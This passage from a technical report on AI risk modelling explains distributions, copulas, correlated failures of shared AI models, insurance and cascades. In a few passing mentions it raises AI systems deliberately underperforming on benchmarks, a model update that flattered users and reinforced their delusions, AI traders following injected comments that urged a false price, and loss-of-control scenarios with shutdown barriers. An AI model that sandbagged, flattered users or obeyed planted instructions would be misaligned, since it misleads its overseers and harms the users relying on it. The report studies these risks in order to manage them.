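The two scenarios in which AI appeared to lower the risk were espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 would slow down or mislead people who were already highly skilled. That is possible, but the team identified another cause, which has to do with how the model turns ranges into averages. For quantities it used a PERT distribution, whose mean is

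(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose a baseline estimate has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 79. Its mean is (1 + 40 + 79) / 6 = 20. A simulated expert who thinks AI will help attackers slightly might raise the most likely value to 12, but give a range of only 8 to 16. The mean is then (8 + 48 + 16) / 6 = 12, which is 40% below the baseline even though the expert predicted an increase.

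The simulated experts often gave ranges much narrower than the baseline's. The narrow ranges also lowered individual factors in scenarios where the total went up, so the seven increases may be too small as well. The count of seven out of nine is therefore weak evidence about which attacks AI makes worse. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' answers produced the following totals.

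| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1,749m |
| AI that solves nearly all benchmark tasks | $30m | $196m | $2,910m |

The top of the 2025 range is about 200 times the bottom, even though these estimates come from the panel that disagreed less.

The simulation varies only the uncertain factors, so the table shows uncertainty about the average annual loss and leaves out variation from one year to the next. The $1,749m figure is therefore not a 95% value at risk. For the bank, the same procedure would produce an average annual loss of $2.56m or $4.36m, depending on the regulator, and would not show the years in which the bank loses $60m.

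This matters less for ransomware than for the bank, because the baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year, enough for good and bad luck to partly cancel out. It matters more for sabotage of a power grid, where most years might have no successful attack and one year might have a disastrous one.

### Dependence in the cybercrime models

The networks represent some dependence well. AI capability is a parent of almost every factor, so a better AI system can increase the number of attackers and their success rate together. The stages of an attack are also conditional on one another, which is enough to calculate the probability that the whole attack succeeds, but not to work backwards from an outcome to its causes. The bank's network can give the probability that oversight had been weak, given that a failure occurred, but Murray and colleagues note that theirs does not support general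 queries of this kind.

The simulation also takes all its values from one expert at a time. To see why, imagine that the bank consults two specialists. One puts the probability of failure under weak oversight at 0.10 and the probability of suspension after such a failure at 0.30. The other says 0.30 and 0.90. Their averages are the familiar 0.20 and 0.60. If the simulation draws the two probabilities from randomly chosen specialists, the bank's expected loss is $3.46m, as before. If it takes both from the same specialist, the expected loss is

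0.30 × ($2.86m + $16.78m) / 2 + 0.70 × $1.38m = $3.91m

where $2.86m and $16.78m are the expected losses under weak oversight according to each specialist. The result is higher because the specialist who expects more failures also expects a harsher regulator. Mixing their answers would lose this connection.

Sampling by expert does not capture dependence that every expert believes in. Suppose they all think AI is equally likely to give criminals minor or major help. With minor help, there are 10 groups with a 5% success rate, and with major help, 30 groups with a 15% success rate. At 200 attempts per group each year, that gives 100 or 900 successful attacks a year, an average of 500. A model that draws the number of groups and the success rate separately gives an average of only 400, which is 20 groups times 200 attempts times a 10% success rate.

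*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its model omits the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, though a higher chance of success should attract more of them. The team could have represented this link with a common parent node or a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. It decided against copulas to keep the model simple. Experts would also have had to estimate how strongly the two factors move together, which is harder than estimating either one alone.

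Other simplifications probably lower the estimates further. The damage distributions have a fixed maximum, so they exclude larger losses. The team set the leak terms to zero, so routes to success that the model omits have no probability. The team also did not model extreme losses separately, which it says probably understates the risk where losses have fat tails.

Some omissions cause the models to overestimate risk. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, although a developer's safeguards may limit that access. They also assume that defenders do not respond, though companies can use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. Since other omissions lead to underestimates, the totals are not a reliable lower or upper limit on the actual risk.

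All nine models also use the same two benchmarks, and eight rely entirely on one AI model's estimates. If the benchmarks understate what AI can do, perhaps because testers did not draw out its full abilities or because it deliberately underperformed, all nine models' estimates are likely to be too low. According to the methodology paper, an explicit node for this possibility would probably outweigh any other parameter. Agreement among the nine models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent studies would be.

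### A delivery business with and without AI

Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* is closer to the bank's problem, since it models how an organisation's losses change when it adopts AI. Its example is an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Each stage has a single distribution without AI and two with it, one for ordinary days and one for rare failures. These failures have a probability of about 2% in forecasting and picking.

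| Stage | Without AI | With AI, ordinary day | With AI, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting error | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 15 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, mean 3.7 |
| Picking time | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | Pareto |
| Delivery time | Lognormal, mean 3.1 | Lognormal, mean 2.4 | Weibull |

The parameters are hypothetical. Where data on AI are missing, Perrier proposes using "lookalike" distributions. For example, an analyst might start with the distribution of picking times for older warehouse machinery, add a small probability of an extreme failure, and revise both as data on the AI system accumulate.

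The simulation links the stages with a Gaussian copula, which can understate how often extreme outcomes occur together. For each simulated day, it draws three correlated numbers between 0 and 1, one per stage, and converts each into an error or a time using that stage's distribution.

| | No AI | AI picking only | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.97 | 10.86 | 11.83 |
| Probability of exceeding 30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
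| 95% value at risk | 42.84 | 37.78 | 30.58 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |

Using AI at every stage lowers the value at risk by more than a quarter but raises the expected shortfall by a quarter. This is a good example of why both measures are needed, because a manager who looked only at value at risk would conclude that full automation was the safest of the three options, even though its average loss on the worst days is larger than that of the other two.

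The numbers do not support any conclusion about AI, partly because the simulation seems to calculate its total by adding a percentage error in forecasting to two lengths of time. Without AI, the means of the three stages are 0, 10 and 3.1, which add up to 13.1, close to the reported total of 12.97. Forecasting errors can also be negative, so forecasting too little demand appears to cancel out slow picking. The total would be below zero on roughly a fifth of the simulated days without AI.

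Forecasting would account for about 90% of the variance in this total if the stages were independent. The fall in value at risk from 42.84 to 30.58 therefore comes mostly from the assumption that AI reduces the standard deviation of forecasting errors from 15 to 10.

The simulation's "extreme" forecasting errors are also usually smaller than its ordinary ones, so forecasts are usually better on days when the AI forecaster fails than on normal days. The "extreme" errors average 3.7, while ordinary errors with AI have a standard deviation of 10 and an average size of about 8. Only about one in twenty "extreme" errors is larger than 10.

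The high expected shortfall under full automation must therefore have another cause. Picking failures do not seem to be it, because the version that uses AI only for picking includes them and has a lower expected shortfall than the version without AI. That leaves delivery failures, a change in how the stages depend on one another, or a few very large values drawn by chance. The paper gives no numerical values for the parameters of the Pareto and Weibull distributions, so readers cannot tell which it was.

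Perrier also ran a version based on a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between states such as "operational", "minor failure" and "major failure" with probabilities that depend on its current state. In this version, full automation made every measure worse: the mean rose from 39.57 to 43.94, the 95% value at risk from 91.44 to 166.60, and the expected shortfall from 129.83 to 210.77. The two versions use different inputs as well as different kinds of dependence, so the choice of method may not be what reversed the result. But the paper's conclusion that AI typically lowers the average is true only of the copula version.

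An appendix suggests asking a language model for artificial data when real records are scarce. In its example, the analyst asks for five random forecasting errors from a system that is usually accurate but occasionally produces large outliers. The resulting data may be useful for testing software, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about how AI fails, because the analyst has already specified the pattern of errors in the request.

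### Models of losing control of AI

The cybercrime method compares attacks with and without AI. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, has no such baseline because the risk does not exist without AI. It also has no past cases from which to estimate how often the first step occurs. Most work on this risk has therefore focused on which events could lead to others.

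The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (2021–22) used Analytica to build one of the most extensive maps of this kind. It connected disputed questions, such as how advanced AI might arise and how quickly it might improve, to scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The software could accept probabilities, but the project's main product was the structure of the argument. Such a map can show which disagreements matter for the outcome, but it can't show how much they matter unless people agree on the numbers.

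*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used a fault tree for the events that would lead to a catastrophe. It added influence diagrams for possible interventions, because a fault tree alone cannot represent decisions.

More recent proposals are also mostly qualitative. Touzet and colleagues illustrate loss of control with a bow-tie diagram, which places the critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards appear as barriers on either side. For example, testing for abnormal behaviour might prevent the event, and a coordinated international shutdown might limit the harm. An analyst could turn this into a Bayesian network, but would have to estimate how likely each barrier is to fail, and whether an AI system capable of defeating one could also defeat the others.

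Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands and suggest Bayesian networks for groups of interdependent pathways. Bands avoid false precision when nobody can distinguish a probability of 0.1% from 0.5%, but they are less helpful when a decision depends on a difference within one band.

By September 2026, AI risk modelling had no agreed method. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most work on catastrophic AI risk remained qualitative, with few ways to compare scenarios or assign them probabilities. It compares SaferAI's approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using Bayesian networks, and treats neither as ready for use at scale. Several of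 its authors also worked on the SaferAI models, so they were partly assessing their own method.

### What a deployment decision would still need

Murray and colleagues hope that AI companies will use models like theirs when deciding whether to release a system. Their comparison does not quite fit that decision, because its baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Suppose a type of attack would cost $100m a year without AI, costs $300m with the AI systems already available, and would cost $310m if a company released a new one. Measured against the baseline without AI, the new system appears to add $210m, but releasing it adds only $10m. The company needs the $10m figure to decide whether to release the system, while a government concerned with AI as a whole may care more about the $210m.

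The company would also need to account for its safeguards. The team suggests multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets past them, but left this step out because determined attackers could still get around most safeguards. A single multiplier would be enough only if every kind of attacker were equally likely to succeed, and a safeguard that stops amateurs may do little against a state.

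Perrier's comparison of no, partial and full automation is closer to a decision node, since it simulates each option separately. It leaves out the business's earnings from automation, how well staff would supervise the AI, and whether a regulator would intervene. Regulatory delay appears only as a possible reason for slow delivery. If the bank's analyst had built a model with the same gaps in supervision and regulation, the only loss in it would be a 9.5% chance of a $10m failure. The expected loss would be $0.95m instead of $3.46m, and the bank would deploy the agent expecting to earn about $2m a year.

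## Correlated failures and shared AI models

Two companies' AI agents may fail in the same week because one passed the other a corrupted file, or because both companies built on the same AI model and its developer released a faulty update. In the second case, the failures are correlated because they have a common cause. Neither agent affects the other, and repairing one doesn't repair the other. Failures that spread from agent to agent need a different kind of risk model, one that accounts for the order of events.

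A common cause need not change any single company's expected loss. The bank's agent fails with probability 0.095 whether or not its failures are correlated with those of other banks' agents. Correlation matters to anyone who counts on several systems not failing at once, such as an insurer with many customers, a bank with dozens of agents, or an engineer who adds one safeguard behind another.

### How correlation limits diversification

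Correlation, written ρ, is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that rise and fall in perfect step. Suppose n losses each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum then consists of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If ρ is 0, the variance of the average loss shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ². With 100 losses and a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.208σ², about the same as for five independent losses. Adding more losses barely reduces the variance, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/ρ = 5 independent losses.

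The annual loss of a bank like the one in the example has a standard deviation of about $12.5m. If an insurer covers 100 such banks, the standard deviation of the average loss per bank is $1.25m when the losses are independent and $5.7m when their correlation is 0.2.

A fault in a shared AI model could easily produce a correlation of that size. Suppose all 100 banks use one model, which has a 5% chance of a serious defect in any year. Each agent fails with probability 0.665 in a year with the defect and 0.065 in a year without it. The overall probability is still 0.05 × 0.665 + 0.95 × 0.065 = 0.095, but the correlation between any two banks' failures is now 0.2. The insurer still expects an average of 9.5 failures a year, but the expected number is about 67 in the one year in twenty when the model has the defect and six or seven in other years.

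The correlation alone does not determine how bad the worst years are. A milder defect that occurs in 20% of years and raises each agent's probability of failure from about 0.03 to 0.36 gives the same overall probability of failure and the same correlation. Years with the defect would have about 36 failures instead of 67.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability q into two parts. With probability βq, a common cause disables every component in the group, and with probability (1 − β)q, the component fails by itself. The probability that three components all fail is then approximately

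βq + [(1 − β)q]³

Suppose the bank has three safeguards against wrong payments, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that makes all three fail, the probability is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

Shared failures change which improvements are worth making. If the safeguards failed independently, adding a fourth would make a total failure a hundred times rarer, but with shared failures it makes almost no difference. Making each of the three safeguards ten times as reliable, with β unchanged, reduces the risk by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a thousand expected under independence. The bank may do better to find out what the safeguards have in common and remove it.

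Shared failures multiply the risk by a smaller factor when fewer components have to fail. A majority vote among three systems goes wrong if two of them do, which happens 0.03% of the time under independence and 0.12% of the time with the shared failures. That is a fourfold increase, compared with a thousandfold increase for the failure of all three.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either all the components or none of them. Engineers can often estimate β from records of similar equipment, but few such records exist for AI safeguards.

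Safeguards can also fail together simply because they find the same cases hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from Eckhardt and Lee's earlier work on independently written software. Let b be the probability that one system makes an error on a given case, and t the probability that a second system misses that error when checking. Both vary from case to case. Even if the two systems are independent on every individual case, an error gets past both with probability

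(average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one system are also hard for the other. Suppose 90% of the bank's payments are routine and 10% are unusual. The agent makes errors on 1% of routine payments and 20% of unusual ones, or 2.9% overall. A second AI model reviews its work and misses 10% of errors on routine payments and 60% on unusual ones, an average of 15% across all payments. The share of payments with an uncaught error is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 1.29%, about three times the 0.44% obtained by multiplying the two averages.

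The bank could easily overlook this when testing the reviewer. If it planted errors in randomly chosen payments, the reviewer would miss 15% of them, but the reviewer misses 44% of the errors that the agent actually makes. Ghanem proposes dividing the second rate by the first to measure how far two systems are from independence. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and here it is about 3. To calculate the ratio, the bank would need a good sample of the agent's own errors, including some that the reviewer missed, so people would have to check some payments thoroughly.

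An influence diagram can represent the problem with a node for the type of payment and arrows from that node to both the agent's error and the reviewer's miss.

### Copulas and joint extremes

An analyst may know roughly how large each of two losses can be without knowing what links them. A copula lets her choose the link separately. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution of two quantities X and Y has the form

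P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where F and G give the marginal distributions and C is the copula. F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, so it expresses a loss as a rank between 0 and 1. The copula describes how the ranks go together. If both quantities vary continuously, only one copula fits their joint distribution. The theorem also works in reverse: any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution, so the analyst can change the dependence and leave each loss's own distribution alone.

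With a Gaussian copula, a computer draws two correlated numbers from a normal distribution and uses them to find the ranks. With a t copula, the computer divides both numbers by the same random factor before finding the ranks. When the factor is small, both numbers move far from zero together, much as a shared shock would move two losses. The factor varies more when a setting called the degrees of freedom is lower.

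The table gives the probability that one loss is among its worst cases, given that the other is among its own worst cases. Both copulas have a correlation of 0.5.

| Worst cases | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The bottom row is the tail dependence. For a t copula with ν degrees of freedom it equals

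2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where T is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For a Gaussian copula it is zero at any correlation below 1, so sufficiently extreme losses become almost unrelated. Perrier's simulation of a delivery business made this assumption about its worst days.

The choice of copula therefore matters more for decisions that depend on more extreme outcomes. The t copula makes joint extremes 1.4 times as likely as the Gaussian copula does at the 5% level, and almost five times as likely at the 0.1% level.

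Data can rarely settle the choice between the Gaussian and t copulas. In 1,000 days of records, the Gaussian copula predicts an average of 1.3 days on which both losses are among their worst 1%, and the t copula predicts 2.9. Either could easily produce two such days. Fitting both copulas to the whole record gives a better comparison, but the result then depends mostly on ordinary days, and the worst days may have different causes. An organisation with only a few years of annual losses cannot tell the two copulas apart.

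The analyst has to rely on what she knows about the causes. If many small influences link the losses, a Gaussian copula may be adequate. If one event could push both losses to an extreme, she needs tail dependence. The t copula provides it, but also makes unusually good outcomes coincide and keeps a tail dependence of about 0.08 even at zero correlation. When the common cause is as specific as a faulty model update, it is usually better to give it its own node. The bank can then ask what would make a faulty update less likely or less damaging, which a correlation of 0.5 does not help with.

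### Evidence that AI models err together

Researchers have measured how similar the errors of different AI models are, though seldom in deployed systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used two collections of benchmark results, covering 349 and 71 models, and ran a related analysis of 20 models on résumés. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) report that the rate of agreement was roughly 60%. Models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten.

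Some of this agreement was between models with no known connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so correlated failures may not disappear as models improve.

Benchmarks can exaggerate how often models fail together, because models also agree on a "wrong" answer when the answer key is mistaken. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed 160 questions out of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others, but some of this agreement came from flaws in the test. Faulty questions could also distort comparisons between models, since they make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors when it makes few real ones.

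Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much error each of 703 pairs of models shared beyond what the other 36 models' answers to the same questions would predict. This comparison allowed for questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. On their scale, 0 means no more shared error than expected and 1 is the maximum. The excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most. They measured similarity by how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together, after correcting for the characters the texts contained. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the excess shared error, but would not remove it.

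Multiple-choice answers are very different from failures of working software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides closer evidence by repeating a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program. The programmers' versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 test cases and ran each on the same million random inputs.

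Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they occurred across different tools and programming languages. The specification is decades old, so the models may have seen some of the same solutions in training, and failures on new software might be less alike.

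Majority voting still reduced failures. The researchers tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Part of this improvement came from outvoting a few very poor programs. If all 48 had failed equally often, the number of joint failures expected under independence would have been about 169 instead of 115.

Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed, so all the failures occurred in the other 5,452, which must have failed about 416 times each on average. A majority can be wrong only on the 429 inputs where at least two programs failed, so these groups failed on nearly all of them. One fault shared by 18 of the 48 programs would explain the pattern well, since 5,406 groups contain at least two of those 18. Voting seems to have removed nearly all the isolated errors, but almost none of the shared ones in groups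 where at least two programs had the common fault.

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its value, then measured how strongly the rest correlated between models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, while having the same provider made no significant difference.

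The finding about capability agrees with what Kim and colleagues found in a much larger sample, but the finding about providers is weak. The seven models came from a list with two from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs could have had the same provider. The pairs also overlap, because each model appears in six of them, and an ordinary regression on overlapping pairs can make a result look more certain than it is. Tieman and Markou avoided this problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

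Ross and colleagues also found that correlated behaviour can be useful. In their simulated market, AI traders with accurate information kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. They then showed every AI trader eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In an all-AI market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of random traders. The comments included an instruction to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience. But the result suggests that a deployment model may need a node for shared information as well as one for a shared AI model.

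Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the variance formula, averaging three such forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the value the formula approaches as the number of models grows.

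The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models share particular mistakes. If an event with a 70% chance does not happen, every well-calibrated forecaster is wrong in the same direction, and using a different model would not prevent that. Neither this figure nor any of the other measurements is a suitable value for the correlation between two agents' failures in a deployment model. The measurements are good evidence against assuming independence, but much weaker evidence about what to assume instead.

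### A loss floor that more agents do not lower

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines what happens when an organisation or an economy keeps adding agents that use the same model. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

Each agent's loss has two parts. One is the agent's own, independent of the others and with an average of μ. The other comes from a shock to the shared model, which occurs with probability p and costs an average of M per agent. As the number of agents grows, their own losses average out to μ. The average loss per agent then approaches M + μ if the shock occurs and μ if it does not. Provided that p is no larger than the share of worst cases being measured, 1 − τ, the expected shortfall approaches

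Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

The expected loss is Mp + μ. Neither depends on the number of agents.

In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a shared shock has a 3% chance of occurring and causes a loss of 1 unit, and the agents' own losses average 0.15. The expected loss is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The worst 5% of cases include all of the 3% with a shock, so the 95% expected shortfall should approach 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75. With as many as 2,048 agents, the simulation gave 0.752. Without a shared shock, the shortfall fell towards the expected loss.

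Another simulation estimated how much capital each agent needs to cover losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a group of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they share a model. The simulation links the agents through a Gaussian copula, which lacks tail dependence, so a copula with tail dependence might have given a figure higher than $782.

All these parameters are illustrative. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, since a shock that hits every agent cannot average out. The size of the floor depends on the probability of the shock and the loss it causes, and Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating such numbers as the main open problem. If the shock had a probability of 0.3% instead of 3%, the floor would be 0.21 and the expected loss 0.153. The shared model would then matter much less at the 95% level, though a shock would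 still cause just as large a loss.

The theorem is most useful as a warning against a common shortcut, which is to test one agent thoroughly and then divide its variance by the number of agents. This understates the part of the variance that the agents share, however accurate the test was.

### Concentrated providers and possible remedies

A common shock can reach many organisations because, by Trout and colleagues' estimate, most deployments depend on three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They add that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents use. These figures are uncertain. Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on the same three model providers, and their lead author works for an AI insurance company.

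Market share shows how many customers a fault could reach, but not how likely the fault is or how many of them it would harm. Two customers of one provider may use different models, instructions and safeguards. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concludes that the failure of a major provider would break the independence between claims that insurance relies on, and some insurers already exclude such losses. Unlike a hurricane, a change in a model's behaviour has no obvious outside trigger and no physical scale of severity.

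The simplest remedy is a backup provider, which most application developers already keep ready, according to Trout and colleagues. A backup should work well against an outage at a single company if it is available when needed. Leung and colleagues warn that the second supplier must have real capacity. If a large provider goes down, thousands of its customers may turn to the same alternatives within minutes. If two providers were each unavailable 1% of the time, both would be unavailable at the same time 0.01% of the time if their outages were independent, but about 0.11% if a tenth of each provider's outages had a common cause, such as a failure at a cloud company that hosts both.

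A backup model helps little when nobody has noticed a fault in the main one. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. The model was available throughout, so a system that switched to a backup provider only during outages would have kept using it.

An organisation can instead spread its agents across several models all the time. Trout and colleagues point out that even a single provider offers model families with different weaknesses. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, dividing the agents equally between two models, each with its own independent 3% chance of a shock, lowers the expected shortfall from 0.75 to 0.66, and using ten models would lower it to about 0.32. The expected loss stays at 0.18 because each agent is as likely to suffer a shock as before.

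The benefit of using two models is sensitive to the faults they share. If a third of each model's shocks also hit the other, using two models leaves the 95% expected shortfall at 0.75, because years with a shock to either model make up just under 5% of all years and the worst 5% therefore still contains every shock. Two models would still reduce the chance of losing the whole fleet at once from 3% to about 1%, which might be worth paying for if the organisation could survive losing half. Tieman and Markou's results suggest choosing models by measuring how they fail, instead of assuming that different brands will fail differently. Ghanem also recommends safeguards of another kind for the faults they can cover. For example, a fixed limit on payment size does not depend on any model's judgement.

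Rapid patching can greatly reduce the losses from a fault. If a fault causes losses at a steady rate, finding and repairing it in three days instead of thirty avoids 90% of them. Trout and colleagues argue that AI developers replace so much of their technology every few months that hidden faults have less time to accumulate. They also report that researchers have found and quickly patched flaws that could have spread through a provider's customers.

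But a patch comes too late for a payment that the bank cannot recover, and an update sent to every agent at once can itself be a common cause of failure. Releasing updates in stages helps with both problems. Nagaraj and Lee show that for irreversible losses, the part of the floor that comes from the shared shock is proportional to the share of agents exposed to it. In their example, the total floor is 0.304 when every agent is exposed and 0.157 when half are. A bank could update a tenth of its agents first and monitor them before updating the rest, although this helps only with faults that appear during the wait.

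Human reviewers may also lack the independence that AI reviewers lack, if AI errors spread to them. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. After accounting for the human forecasts' movement towards the actual outcomes, Spiro estimated that they moved 2.3% of the way towards the AI forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study therefore had little power to detect a small influence, but its results make a large influence on these forecasters unlikely.

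That offers limited comfort to an organisation deploying AI now. The study compared the first human forecasts made after February 1, 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, with the forecasts of models released later. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. An employee who spends all day approving an agent's work may be far more inclined to trust it.

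People may share an AI model's blind spots without having used one, because the models learned from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users tended to overestimate probabilities on largely the same topics as the models did (a correlation of 0.87), though Spiro had only five topics to compare. The bank can test its human reviewers as it would an AI reviewer, by checking whether they miss the agent's own errors more often than errors planted at random.

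## Compounding failures, cascades and feedback

A failure of the bank's agent compounds the risk of suspension in two ways. It raises the probability of a suspension from 0.02 to about 0.45, and a failure and a suspension together cost $30m more than the sum of their separate costs. The table shows the bank's expected loss with and without each effect.

| | No extra cost when both occur | $30m extra when both occur |
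|---|---|---|
| Failure leaves the probability of suspension at 0.02 | $1.35m | $1.41m |
| Failure raises the probability of suspension | $2.17m | $3.46m |

The extra cost adds only $0.06m if the two events rarely coincide, and the higher probability alone adds $0.82m, but together they add $2.11m. Prompt reporting to the regulator might make a suspension less likely, while a manual process that can take over the agent's work would reduce its cost. If that process removed the whole $30m, deployment would earn $0.83m on average.

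### Feedback and time slices

The bank's diagram ends with the suspension, but a suspension may lead the bank to improve its oversight, which makes failures less likely. An arrow from Suspension back to Oversight would create a loop, and an influence diagram cannot contain one.

Arrows in both directions between two nodes can produce probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose an analyst draws only Oversight and Failure, with an arrow each way. The probability of failure is 0.20 under weak oversight and 0.05 under strong oversight, as before. Oversight is weak with probability 0.10 if there has been a failure and 0.30 if there has not. Multiplying the two probabilities for each of the four combinations gives 0.02, 0.24, 0.045 and 0.665. The four combinations cover every case, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but these add up to 0.97. The analyst has used one node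 for both oversight before the failure and oversight after it.

A dynamic Bayesian network solves this by giving each period, or time slice, its own copy of every node. Arrows may run within a period or forward to the next one, but never back:

Oversight₁ → Failure₁ → Suspension₁ → Oversight₂ → Failure₂ → …

Suppose the regulator lifts any suspension at the end of the year, and a suspended bank with weak oversight has a 0.8 probability of fixing it. Oversight otherwise stays the same. The probability of weak oversight in the second year is 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.0408 = 0.267, and the probability of failure falls from 0.095 to 0.090.

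The feedback matters much more for a bank that has already had a failure. Without it, a failure in the first year would raise the probability of one in the second from 0.095 to 0.145, because the first failure would be evidence of weak oversight, not because it would cause the second. With the feedback, the probability after a failure is only 0.099. An analyst with records from many such banks might conclude that failures in successive years are nearly independent, when two strong effects are almost cancelling out.

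Adding time slices to the network adds parameters. The one-year network has seven probabilities: one for oversight, two for failure and four for suspension. Linking oversight to the previous year's oversight and suspension takes four more. These 11 are enough for any number of years if the probabilities never change, but a ten-year model in which they change every year needs 97. The four probabilities that link one year to the next are also hard to estimate, since few companies have been through a suspension. Yearly slices are also too long to show a cascade that is over in a week.

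### When failures trigger more failures

An AI agent that writes a wrong figure in a shared file may cause errors by other agents, which may cause still more. Suppose each failure directly triggers m others on average. The first failure then leads to m failures, those lead to m², and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

| m | Expected total | Expected total if m is 0.01 higher |
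|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | No finite limit |

When m is close to 1, small errors in it greatly change the expected total. An analyst who estimates m at 0.90 when it is really 0.95 is off by about 5% but predicts only half the expected number of failures. Uncertainty about m also raises the expected total. If m is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the average total is 13.3, although the average m of 0.90 would give 10. A two-level simulation should therefore draw m in its outer loop instead of using a single estimate.

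The formula also shows the value of stopping failures from spreading. With m at 0.90, a safeguard that halves the number of initial failures halves the total. One that halves m reduces the average total per initial failure from 10 to 1.8.

The average can be a poor guide to any one cascade. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a paper on high-frequency trading systems, gives a Borel distribution for cascade size, which applies if the number of failures each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution. With m at 0.90, 41% of initial failures trigger nothing, and the standard deviation of cascade size is 30 failures. A bank could easily see its first two failures cause no others and wrongly conclude that its agents do not affect one another.

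### Self-exciting processes

The branching calculation gives the number of failures but not their timing. A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, adds this by making each failure temporarily raise the rate of further failures. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

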